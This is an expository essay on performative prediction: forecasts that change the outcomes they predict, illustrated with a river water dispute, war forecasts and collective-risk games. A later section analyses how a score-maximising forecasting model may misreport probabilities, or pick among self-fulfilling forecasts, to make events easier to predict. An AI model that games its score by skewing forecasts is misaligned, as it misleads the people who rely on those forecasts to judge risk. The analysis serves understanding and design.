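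A conditional forecast avoids the problem here, because B resists with probability 0.6 if A draws, whatever the checker's output. But if A publishes its conditional forecast and B knows the rule, B can again infer from the forecast what A will do. In Assurance, the chance that A would meet resistance if it drew drops from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises past the threshold, so no forecast is accurate. In Chicken, that chance jumps from 0 to 1, so forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate, and they correspond to the game's two equilibria in which neither side randomizes.

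### Tossing a coin at the threshold

In the insurer's example, one change to A's rule makes an accurate forecast possible. A still draws when the forecast is below 0.3 and holds when it is above 0.3, but tosses a fair coin when it is exactly 0.3. At that forecast, A draws half the time and B resists 60% of the time, so the probability of conflict is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the forecast.

If B resists with probability r, and r is above 0.3, A has to draw with probability 0.3/r. This is three-quarters if r is 0.4 and one-third if r is 0.9. The probability of conflict is 0.3 for any such r, so the limit on acceptable risk has become the actual rate of conflict.

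A could instead lower its chance of drawing gradually, from 1 at a forecast of 0.25 to 0 at a forecast of 0.35, so that the result doesn't depend on how A responds to a forecast of exactly 0.3. The map is then continuous, so the 1954 theorem applies, and 0.3 is again the accurate forecast. But repeated correction would still miss it. A forecast of 0.31 gives an actual probability of 0.24, a forecast of 0.24 gives 0.6, and a forecast of 0.6 gives 0.

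Machine learning researchers usually randomize over the forecasts rather than the actions. Farina and Perdomo show that a forecaster who picks at random among several models can always come as close as desired to performative stability, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes this as a significant departure from earlier work, because the result puts no restriction on how people respond. Randomizing also avoids the need to find a single stable model, which can be extremely hard to compute even when one exists.

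On the river, A might forecast 0.30 in half of all seasons, chosen at random, and 0.31 in the rest. It would draw in the first group and hold in the second, and clashes would happen in 30% of seasons overall. But an insurer who sorted the records by forecast would find clashes in 60% of the seasons with a forecast of 0.30 and in none of those with 0.31. Perdomo proves that randomized forecasts can be calibrated however people react, but his methods guarantee this for checks that vary continuously with the forecast, which barely distinguish 0.30 from 0.31. If A instead tosses a coin to decide whether to draw or hold, the forecast is 0.30 every season and also passes the insurer's check.

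Game theorists use randomizing for a similar purpose. Holmes and Moriarty have no equilibrium in which each settles on one station, because one of them would always want to change, but the game theory that Morgenstern later founded with John von Neumann gives them one in which both choose at random. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) connects performative prediction to game theory by matching performatively stable models with Nash equilibria.

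A's coin toss at the threshold makes the forecast accurate, but it is not an equilibrium of Chicken, so neither side has a reason to keep behaving as the forecast assumes. With the payoffs given earlier and B resisting 60% of the time, drawing is worth 3 less to A on average than not drawing. If A draws half the time, resisting is worth −1.5 to B and accepting is worth 0.5. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each side stands firm only 30% of the time.

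Deciding by coin toss is also odd for a safety rule. Once the coin has come up "draw", the chance of a clash is 0.6, twice the limit. If A runs its checker again then, A will hold, and the published forecast of 0.3 will have been wrong. So A has to bind itself to the coin and ignore what it knows after the toss. That could be reasonable if the limit is meant to cap the number of clashes over many seasons. It makes no sense if the limit is meant to protect B from any single action that is too likely to end in a fight. Such a limit should apply to the forecast conditional on A drawing, in which case A should hold every time and the insurer's accurate forecast is 0.

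Anyone who uses a coin needs a way to prove that the toss was fair. If A draws water in a single season, it may have tossed honestly, or it may have wanted the water and taken it without tossing. A could use a public random number, such as the result of a lottery held after the forecast. But if B's guards could see the result before A acted, they could save their effort for seasons when A was going to draw water, and 0.6 would no longer describe the guards.

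### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) ask which outcome of a game all the players could foresee with certainty and still bring about. Their answer applies to finite games with no element of chance, in which two players take turns, see all earlier moves, and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

In one of their games, adapted here to the river example, A first decides whether to lend B some stored water. If A doesn't, both get 0. If A does, B can either return the water after the harvest, in which case both get 1, or keep it, in which case A gets −1 and B gets 2.

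The standard method works backwards from the last move. If A lends the water, B will keep it, because B gets 2 by keeping it and 1 by returning it. A expects this and doesn't lend, so both get 0, although both would prefer the outcome where A lends and B returns the water.

Fourny and colleagues assume that everybody foresees a given outcome, then check whether it could still happen. If A foresaw that B would keep the water, A wouldn't lend any, and B would have nothing to keep. Predicting that outcome would prevent it, so they discard it. A then chooses between not lending, worth 0, and lending, which can now only lead to the outcome worth 1. So A lends the water and B returns it.

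The general method applies two rules, starting from the first move. First, the players discard an outcome if the player whose turn it is, on foreseeing it, could switch to another move whose remaining outcomes are all better for that player. Second, if all the remaining outcomes of one move are better for that player than all those of the other moves, the player makes that move. Fourny and colleagues prove that in the games they consider, this process always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

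That guarantee doesn't prevent B from exploiting A, because a correctly foreseen and peaceful outcome can still be one in which A always gives way. Suppose that in the Chicken table B first decides whether to post guards, and A sees them before choosing. A clash is worth −7 to B and accepting guarantees B at least 0, so B would avoid a foreseen clash by accepting. The only remaining outcome if B resists is therefore that A holds. That is worth 4 to B, while accepting can bring B at most 1, so B posts guards and A leaves the water alone. The standard method gives the same answer.

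The lending game turns out differently from the standard method because Fourny and colleagues assume that B, deciding whether to return water that A has already lent, reasons, "If I were going to keep the water, A would have foreseen it and would not have lent it." They compare this to Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. "One-boxers" take only the closed box because they think the prediction would have been different if they had chosen differently, while "two-boxers" take both because the money is already there or it isn't. Fourny and colleagues claim only that B's choice and A's earlier one are correlated, as two readings of the same thermometer are, and that it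 is rational for B to take this into account. They don't claim that B's choice causes A's.

The assumption has consequences that are hard to accept. In one example, a forecaster announces either "clash" or "no clash", and B then decides which it will be. The forecaster gets 3 for a correct "clash", 2 for a correct "no clash", 1 for a wrong "no clash" and 0 for a wrong "clash". B's preferences are reversed, so it gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the same four cases. The rules above exclude a wrong "clash", because a forecaster who foresaw it would announce "no clash" and be sure of at least 1. "Clash" can then lead only to a correct forecast, worth 3. So the forecaster announces a clash and B starts one, which is B's worst outcome, when B could have had its best by not starting one. This is Grunberg and Modigliani's game of matching coins, and almost anyone would expect B to falsify the forecast.

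The reasoning is more plausible if something A can inspect beforehand settles B's choice, such as a reputation, a contract or a computer program. Suppose B is either a returner or a keeper, and A lends only if it judges B to be a returner. A judges correctly with probability x. A returner gets 1 when A judges it correctly, so it gets x on average. A keeper gets 2 when A misjudges it, so it gets 2(1 − x) on average. B therefore does better as a returner if x is above 2/3. A's prediction doesn't have to be perfect, but B must already be a returner when A judges it. If B can still change its mind once the water arrives, B gains by keeping the water.

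## Whether a checker can learn a stable forecast, and what stability leaves out

A doesn't know the response map and has only its past forecasts and a record of what followed them. Operators of predictive systems usually deal with bad forecasts by retraining the model on the latest data. But if the old model helped to produce those data, the new model will produce different data and may need retraining in turn. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process ends, in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction in machine learning.

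### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Their framework starts from a distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the distribution of data that would result from using it. If the model is a single published probability p, the distribution map reduces to the response map, which gives the probability of conflict as f(p). A loss function scores each forecast against the outcome. Under squared error, for example, a forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64 (0.8²) if conflict occurs and 0.04 (0.2²) if it doesn't. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that results from using it.

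A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, where performative risk is a model's loss on the data it brings about. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it brings about, no other model would have a lower loss, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Under squared error, the best forecast for a given set of data is the observed frequency, so a single forecast p is stable exactly when it equals the frequency it brings about, f(p) = p.

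With the earlier map f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the stable forecast is 0.2. B then resists 20% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.16. If A publishes 0 instead, B resists 10% of the time and the average error falls to 0.10, the lowest any forecast can achieve. The forecast of 0 is false, but it makes B so much more predictable that A's score improves. It isn't stable, because retraining would raise it to 0.1, then 0.15, and so on towards 0.2.

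The same thing happens when forecasts depend on circumstances. In an example adapted from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, A's forecast of resistance is 0.5 + θ in dry years and 0.5 − θ in wet ones, while the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ in dry years and 0.3 − 0.2θ in wet ones. The stable value of θ is 0.25, which gives accurate forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25. The optimal value is 1/3, which gives forecasts of 0.83 and 0.17 when the actual probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23. An optimal checker exaggerates because this moves the probability of resistance closer to 0 or 1, where B's behaviour is easier to forecast.

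To choose an optimal model, A has to anticipate how B would react to models A has never used. Retraining is much easier because A needs only the latest data.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the data respond to the model and on the shape of the loss. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. For a single probability, ε is the steepest slope of f, rising or falling. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. The higher γ is, the less a shift in the data moves the best model. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, retraining converges to the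 only stable model from any starting point.

Under squared error β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if the steepest slope of f is below 1. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, a checker's forecast that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, halving its distance from the stable value of 0.2 each time. It is within 0.01 of that value after six rounds. With a slope of 0.95 and the same initial distance, it would need 72 rounds, which is a long time if each round takes a season. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of this feedback also determines whether a retrained model can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

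If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The previous section's voters give a candidate a share 1 − p when the forecast is p, a response with a slope of −1, so retraining can alternate between p and 1 − p. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has no curvature. Suppose A scores its forecasts by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. This loss is a straight line in the forecast, so the best forecast is 0 if conflict occurs less than half the time and 1 if it occurs more than half the time. Even if the actual probability falls only from 0.55 at a forecast of 0 to 0.45 at a forecast of 1, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) says that standard convergence results still require the response to be weak relative to the curvature of the loss.

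Retraining can converge to a forecast with a large error. With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the slope is below 1, so retraining converges to 0.5. That forecast is accurate in that B then resists half the time, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the highest any forecast could have. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each have an error of 0.1, because B would then resist 10% or 90% of the time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the response is weak. Under squared error, the distance between them is at most twice the steepest slope of f. With a slope of 0.05 they lie within 0.1 of each other, but with a slope of 0.8 the limit is 1.6, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

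### A map with two resting places

Suppose a monitoring body publishes a probability p that two countries will go to war this year, and the actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This invented map has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, like the bank run in Oesterheld and colleagues' example. The chance of war is still 8% if the forecast is 0, and only 95% if the forecast is 1.

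The slope of the map is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Close to 0.1, each round of retraining shrinks the remaining error to about 40% of its size. Close to 0.6, each round enlarges it by more than a fifth. Two monitoring bodies that start on either side of 0.6 therefore drift apart:

| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower start | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
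| Higher start | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A forecast of 0.6 would be accurate, but retraining reaches it only by starting there, and the slightest sampling error would then push the forecast away. Even a body that moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest frequency drifts away from 0.6, though more slowly.

The steepest slope of this map is about 1.25, so the 2020 theorem doesn't apply. Retraining still settles from every starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to settle on the same forecast each time, and that is the guarantee that matters here. If the body fits its first model to a tense decade and so starts at 0.65, it ends up with accurate forecasts of a 90% chance of war. Calmer data would have led it to equally accurate forecasts of 10%.

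The loss doesn't favour peace either. The average squared error is 0.09 for forecasts of both 0.1 and 0.9. The performatively optimal forecast is 1, because announcing certain war makes war 95% likely and reduces the error to 0.054. Perdomo notes that a loss can reward particular outcomes as well as accuracy. If each war adds 1 to the loss, the best forecast is about 0.02, but the actual chance of war is then 0.08. The body would be keeping the peace by understating the danger, and people who noticed might stop believing it, which would change the map from forecasts to the chance of war.

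### Records that are short and one-sided

These calculations assume that each round reveals the exact frequency of conflict. With limited data, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues can guarantee that retraining gets close to the stable model only if the response is less than half as strong as the limit for exact frequencies. The number of cases their proof requires also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

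A threshold rule makes the data shortage worse, because A gets new data only when it draws water. Suppose B would resist 20% of the time, and A forecasts from the last five seasons in which it drew. There is a 26% chance that B resisted at least twice in those five seasons, which puts the forecast at 0.4 or higher. A then stops drawing, so it collects no new data and gets the same forecast every time it retrains. The forecast is stable only because A has stopped testing it. A could occasionally draw water regardless of the forecast, but that means taking the risks the rule exists to prevent.

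Testing the checker on a few neighbours first can also mislead, because they may react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) examine how well a model trained on a sample will work on a whole population when either may react to its predictions. One of their examples is a navigation app whose makers test it on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and the population does the opposite, so the model fails on release despite excellent trial results.

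Rodemann and colleagues' guarantees on how well a model's results carry over depend on the share of people who change their behaviour because of a prediction. They illustrate this with German labour-market records, where a model picks out job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment and the job centre offers them training. The guarantee weakens as the job centre assigns more people to training. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A conflict checker that prevents many fights therefore has a weak guarantee. They also find, surprisingly, that retraining on a sample already distorted by predictions can improve the guarantee.

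### Checkers that forecast one another

B may also have a checker, which forecasts how likely A is to press its claim. When A retrains, its behaviour changes, which changes the data B's checker trains on. B's behaviour then changes, which alters A's data.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe such systems with a "reflexivity matrix" that has a row and a column for each agent. The entry in row i and column j is an upper bound on how far agent i's retrained model can move when agent j's model moves by one unit. It equals a/μ, where a measures how strongly j's model disturbs the slope of i's loss, and μ is the curvature of that loss. The spectral radius of the matrix, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which a disturbance in the network can grow each round in the long run. If it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single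 set of models, each stable given the others. With only one agent, this condition is the same as the 2020 one.

Suppose each checker affects only the other's data. A's forecast moves by 0.5 for each unit B's moves, and B's moves by 1.5 for each unit A's moves. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.87, so retraining converges. A disturbance of 0.10 in A's forecast becomes 0.15 in B's, then 0.075 back in A's. If A's reaction is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the spectral radius is 1.16 and convergence is not guaranteed. If the reactions are actually that strong, the 0.10 becomes 0.15 in B's forecast and returns to A's as 0.135. The forecasts keep moving until they get close to 0 or 1 or the reactions weaken.

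One side can therefore react strongly without making the pair unstable, if the other side reacts weakly enough. An earlier test required the square root of the sum of the squared effects to be below 1. It would have given 1.58 for the first pair, and so would not have shown that the pair is stable. The difference between the two measures grows with the number of agents. In a ring of ten checkers that each react to one neighbour with strength 0.9, the spectral radius is 0.9, but the older test gives 2.8.

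Even in a stable pair, an error can grow before it shrinks. In the first pair, A's error of 0.10 became an error of 0.15 in B's forecast. If B's stable forecast is 0.2 and its agent also has a threshold of 0.3, an error of that size can raise the forecast to 0.35 and make the agent hold back for a round. Mahrous and Di Pietro likewise note that disturbances may grow temporarily when the spectral radius is below 1.

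They construct systems with a spectral radius above 1 in which no learner that relies on its own observations can avoid losses that accumulate round after round. Each system has one of two hidden states, with equilibria far apart in opposite directions, and so much noise that the agents cannot quickly tell which state the system is in, even if they share their observations. With a spectral radius of 1 + ε, the proof covers at most 1/(2ε) rounds, which is 50 rounds at 1.01 but only three at 1.16. It also doesn't show that every system above 1 is unlearnable. The entries in the matrix are upper limits on the reactions, so a system with a spectral radius above 1 may be stable.

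One remedy is to penalize each checker for moving its forecast away from a fixed reference. If both loss functions have a curvature of 1, a penalty with curvature 0.25 cuts the reactions from 0.9 and 1.5 to 0.72 and 1.2. This lowers the spectral radius to 0.93, which makes the forecasts stable. But each checker then gives the reference a weight of one-fifth, which makes its forecast less accurate when the reference is wrong. If conflict occurs 40% of the time and the reference is 0.2, the checker forecasts 0.36 instead of 0.4.

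Mahrous and Di Pietro also suggest damped retraining, in which agents move only part of the way to their new models. Whether this works depends on the direction of the reactions, which the matrix doesn't record. If a rise in either forecast raises the other, as in a spiral of mutual fear, moving halfway only slows the growth from 16% to 8% a round. If a rise in A's forecast raises B's but a rise in B's lowers A's, the forecasts overshoot in alternate directions, and moving halfway makes them converge.

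The reactions are also hard to measure, since A would need to know how its own best forecast would have changed if B had used a different checker. Past records can mislead A, because a drought may raise both forecasts even if neither affects the other.

### Many forecasters of one outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study agents that all forecast the same outcome and together push it away from what they predict. On the river, these could be farms whose checkers all forecast how crowded a shared channel will be. Each agent has some influence on the outcome and adjusts its model slightly each round in the direction that reduces its error. The setting is otherwise favourable because it has exactly one stable set of models, which is also optimal.

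If the steps are small enough, the agents converge to that set under some technical conditions. But for any fixed step size, their behaviour can become chaotic once their total influence exceeds a certain capacity. Chaotic here means that there are uncountably many starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Since total influence grows with the number of agents, enough agents can cause chaos however small that step size is.

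In one of their simulations, a model divides its weight between two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. With a step size of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, a model that starts at 0.2 moves to about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. At that step size, nearby models stop converging to the stable weight once total influence reaches about 8.5. The agents could avoid this by taking smaller steps as others join, but A may not know how many other checkers are forecasting the same thing.

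### Searching for a stable model

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that no method, including retraining, is likely to find a stable model efficiently in general. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which researchers expect no efficient method. This holds even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. They also prove that the number of retraining rounds can grow exponentially with the number of settings in the model, whatever method chooses the models to try. When εβ/γ is above 1, efficient methods exist only if the excess is very small compared with the precision required.

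This result does not apply to a checker with a single forecast. If the map is continuous, A can publish 0.5, see whether the actual frequency is higher or lower, and keep halving the interval that must contain a fixed point. This takes very little computation but may require a lot of data. In the war example, a forecast of 0.5 leads to war with probability 0.476. The monitoring body would need about 1,700 comparable cases before that difference exceeded two standard errors, and this would settle only the first halving. A checker that has to cover many neighbours, actions and conditions has many settings, so both computation and data may be problems.

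Random mixtures avoid the computational problem. Farina and Perdomo find such a mixture using a learning method with "no regret". Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A method has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Many ordinary methods qualify, including gradient descent with shrinking steps. After T rounds, a forecaster that picks at random among the T models the method produced is stable, up to an error equal to the average regret. This works because each round's data come from the model then in use, so the average loss over the rounds is also the mixture's average loss, apart from noise that cancels out.

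In the insurer's example from the previous section, where A's threshold left no accurate forecast, a checker retrained on only the latest round alternates between forecasts of 0 and 0.6. If it starts at 0 and retrains on the whole record, its forecasts (ignoring chance variation) are 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.36, 0.3 and 0.34. They gather around 0.3, and A draws in on alternate rounds. The result is similar to a coin toss at the threshold, although nobody designed it that way.

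The result extends to any number of agents, however strongly they affect one another, as long as each uses a no-regret method. It is compatible with the findings on reflexivity and chaos because it concerns averages, and the individual models may keep changing. The chaotic learners of Piliouras and Yu also take steps of a fixed size. When the 2020 conditions hold, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows how to turn a stable mixture into a single stable model.

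Farina and Perdomo even allow the data to depend on every model used so far, which suits a neighbour who learns over many seasons. They then guarantee that no fixed model would have done better on the data that arose. Those data may be a poor guide to what A should do. Suppose B posts guards every season because A always holds back when it sees them. A forecast of resistance is right every time, and no other forecast would have done better on the record. If A had drawn water a few times, B might have stopped posting guards, but the record contains no evidence of that.

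### Calibration without smoothness

Perdomo's guarantee for calibration also holds however people react, but it assumes that forecasts affect the outcome and not the circumstances they are based on. A's forecast may change what B does but not the rainfall. Perdomo defines accuracy by a set of tests. Each test weights each case by its circumstances and forecast, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks the overall average, while one that gives dry years a weight of 1 and wet years 0 checks only the dry years.

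One suitable method, called K29, adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each possible forecast, giving more weight to occasions when the circumstances and the forecast were similar. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high. K29 picks a forecast where the total is zero. If the total is positive even at 1, it forecasts 1, and if the total is negative even at 0, it forecasts 0. The finished forecaster picks a past round at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

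This works for any finite collection of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, including tests that use neural networks. It also works for linear functions of the circumstances and simple functions of yes-or-no features, such as small decision trees. The error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases. For ten tests, Perdomo's bound guarantees errors below 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 15,000 cases, and below 0.01 after about 1.5 million. These are worst-case figures, but a farm that sees one outcome per season would need about 15,000 seasons to reach even the first.

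Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster who passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable under squared error. The result therefore has the weaknesses of stability, and it has a further weakness because it is restricted to continuous tests.

In the insurer's example, the checker that outputs 0.30 and 0.31 equally often passes continuous tests because its errors cancel, even though every forecast is off by at least 0.3.

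A's own rule is not continuous, because A draws at a forecast of 0.30 and holds at 0.31. Whenever A draws, the forecast is 0.30 and the chance of conflict is 0.6, twice the limit. The guarantee therefore fails for the one decision A uses the forecast to make, whether to draw or hold. A better learning method would not help, because every possible unconditional forecast in this example is off by at least 0.3.

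Perdomo also constructs a case in which a calibrated forecaster does as badly as possible. The actual probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test as closely as desired. Someone who saw only the data would take this for excellent forecasting of events that the forecasts don't influence. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst performative risk available. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time. If the event is a war, the calibrated forecaster leaves the two sides with an even chance of fighting, although a constant forecast of 0 would have reduced that chance to 1%.

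## Whether the forecaster has reason to report accurately

A forecaster who knows the response map may still publish an inaccurate forecast. A's forecasts could come from a consultant who works for a fee or from a model trained to maximise its score. Either will report accurately only if an accurate forecast earns the highest fee or score.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule sets a payment that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less on average. The quadratic score for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error. A forecast of 0.2 earns 0.92 if there is no conflict and −0.28 if there is one. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p earns on average

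1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The (p − q)² term penalises inaccuracy. The last term penalises unpredictability, which is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. A forecaster that cannot change q can reduce only the penalty for inaccuracy, so it reports q.

If the forecast affects the outcome, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can also earn more by making B easier to predict, as in the previous section. This is true even if the response is weak. If f(p) = 0.28 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 0.35, which earns 0.545 on average. Reporting 0.30 lowers the chance of conflict to 0.34 and earns 0.548, the most that any report can earn. The gain is tiny, but anyone who relies on the report and accepts risks of up to 0.3 would now accept a risk of 0.34.

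A small misreport usually raises the forecaster's expected score, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the misreport while the gain from making the outcome more predictable grows in proportion to it. The argument fails only if the accurate forecast is exactly 0.5 or if small changes in the forecast have no effect on B. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for a smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and a response map drawn at random from a broad class of smooth maps, the probability that the best report is an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

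*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a model could come to choose forecasts for their effects, even if its developers never intended it. The model may compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Competition may favour the models that score best, regardless of how they do it. A model trained on historical data, which it could not influence, may also continue to pursue high scores when its forecasts can affect events.

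### How large the errors are, and a costly repair

Under the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues' limit on the error for a yes-or-no event is the steepest slope of f times the distance between the report and 0.5. That distance is at most 0.5, so the error can never exceed half the steepest slope. In the example above, the limit is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the gap between the report of 0.30 and the actual probability of 0.34. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has a smaller maximum error of about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

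They also simulated forecasters facing linear response maps. With two outcomes, the worst errors under the quadratic score reached the limit for every slope up to 0.5, where the limit is 0.25. At steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, because almost any forecast is nearly self-fulfilling when the slope is close to 1. With five outcomes and 948 random maps, the straight-line distance between the reported and actual lists of probabilities averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These settings are simplified, but the errors would be large enough to put many forecasts on the wrong side of a threshold.

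When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. The error depends on the ratio of the reward for predictability to the penalty for misreporting, and Oesterheld and colleagues keep that ratio small by making both grow exponentially with the forecast. If they grow as e^(Kp), the best report is off by at most the steepest slope divided by K. To keep the error within 0.01 when the slope is 0.5, K has to be 50. The penalty for a small misreport is then about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert paid under this rule would have far more money at stake in the first case than in the second, and a model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has stakes this uneven.

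With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response map of a given steepness. Under any such rule, some different forecasts would give an honest forecaster the same expected score, and a response map can reward switching from one to another by making higher-scoring outcomes more likely. The smallest limit on the error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the steepness. This problem does not arise if the checker only has to record whether there was a conflict, but it does if the checker must distinguish between protests, blockades and fights.

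### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Accuracy doesn't settle what to report when several forecasts would be accurate. For the earlier map of war between two countries, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the average quadratic scores are these:

| Forecast | Actual chance of war | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
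| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

As under squared error, announcing certain war scores best, and a forecaster restricted to accurate forecasts is indifferent between near-certain peace and near-certain war. If the highest accurate forecast were 0.92 instead of 0.9, the forecaster would prefer it, with a score of 0.85. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster choosing among accurate forecasts always scores best with either the lowest or the highest.

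Under the exponential rule, the forecaster prefers the highest fixed point if the stakes rise with the forecast and the lowest if they fall. An organisation that wants peace could therefore choose the version with falling stakes. But on this map, K must be about 25 to keep the error within 0.05, and the penalty for a small misreport is then almost 500 million times as large at 0.1 as at 0.9.

The body could instead use a method that treats the outcome as given when choosing the forecast, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price. They consider such methods safer because they don't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But whether the result is peace or war then depends on the starting point, as the previous section showed.

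### When accurate forecasts leave everyone worse off

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this choice in a game of collective risk. Each player starts with some money and can pay part of it to help prevent a disaster. If too few pay, everybody risks losing what they have. Paying is worthwhile only for a player who expects their contribution to be the last one needed. A central forecaster predicts what each player will do, the players respond, and the forecaster retrains to predict that each will repeat their last action.

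Suppose ten farms will avoid a ruinous feud if at least five cut back their pumping, and every farm believes the forecast. If the forecaster names exactly five farms, the forecast comes true, because each of the five sees that only four others will cut back and that it must too, while the rest see that they aren't needed. If the forecaster names seven, no single farm is needed, so none cuts back. If it names three, no single farm can bring the total to five, so again none cuts back. If it names four, each of the other six tries to supply the missing contribution, so the next forecast names six and none cuts back. From then on, the forecaster correctly predicts that no farm will cut back.

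Only one of the eleven possible starting totals avoids the feud, so if all are equally likely, the chance of avoiding it is 1 in 11. With a hundred farms, of which fifty are needed, the chance is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, in groups where everybody affects everybody else, the probability that cooperation disappears approaches 1 as the group grows.

They then simulated 20 players on a network, each of whom needed enough of its neighbours to cooperate. The players trusted the forecaster more when its past forecasts had been more accurate. A neural network trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was only 20% or 30%. One trained for the players' welfare produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts.

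A forecaster may be unable both to report accurately and to get everyone to cooperate. Suppose three players stand in a row. Each end player succeeds only if it and the middle player both cooperate, while the middle player succeeds if any two of the three cooperate. If the middle player hears that both end players will cooperate, it sees no need to do so itself, and the end players then fail. The forecaster can get all three to cooperate only by understating how likely one end player is to do so. The middle player then loses some trust in the forecaster, which has to rebuild that trust later with accurate forecasts.

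The 1 in 101 figure assumes that everyone responds at once to an exact count. Real people don't, so it isn't an estimate of what would happen on a river. But even without that assumption, several forecasts may each be accurate if published, and somebody or something then has to choose among them. Góis and colleagues, who consider it unethical to publish forecasts known to be false, argue that pursuing accuracy alone is therefore not neutral.

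### Forecasts about an action nobody takes

A conditional forecast ("if A draws, will B resist?") removes the contradictions that A's threshold creates, provided B's disposition is fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the forecast has to condition on variables whose values, once known, leave it with no further effect on the outcome. In the paper's example, officials impose social distancing if they expect many Covid cases, and distancing prevents the cases. No unconditional forecast of the number of cases can be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do.

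They prove that if all one knows is which variables influence which, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only when there is such a separation. A's action separates the forecast from B's resistance if A keeps the forecast secret. If A publishes it, B can react to it directly, and the separation is lost. Conditioning on more variables may help. If publication matters only because it leads B to hire guards, A can forecast resistance separately with and without guards. Before it draws, A then has to find out whether B has hired them.

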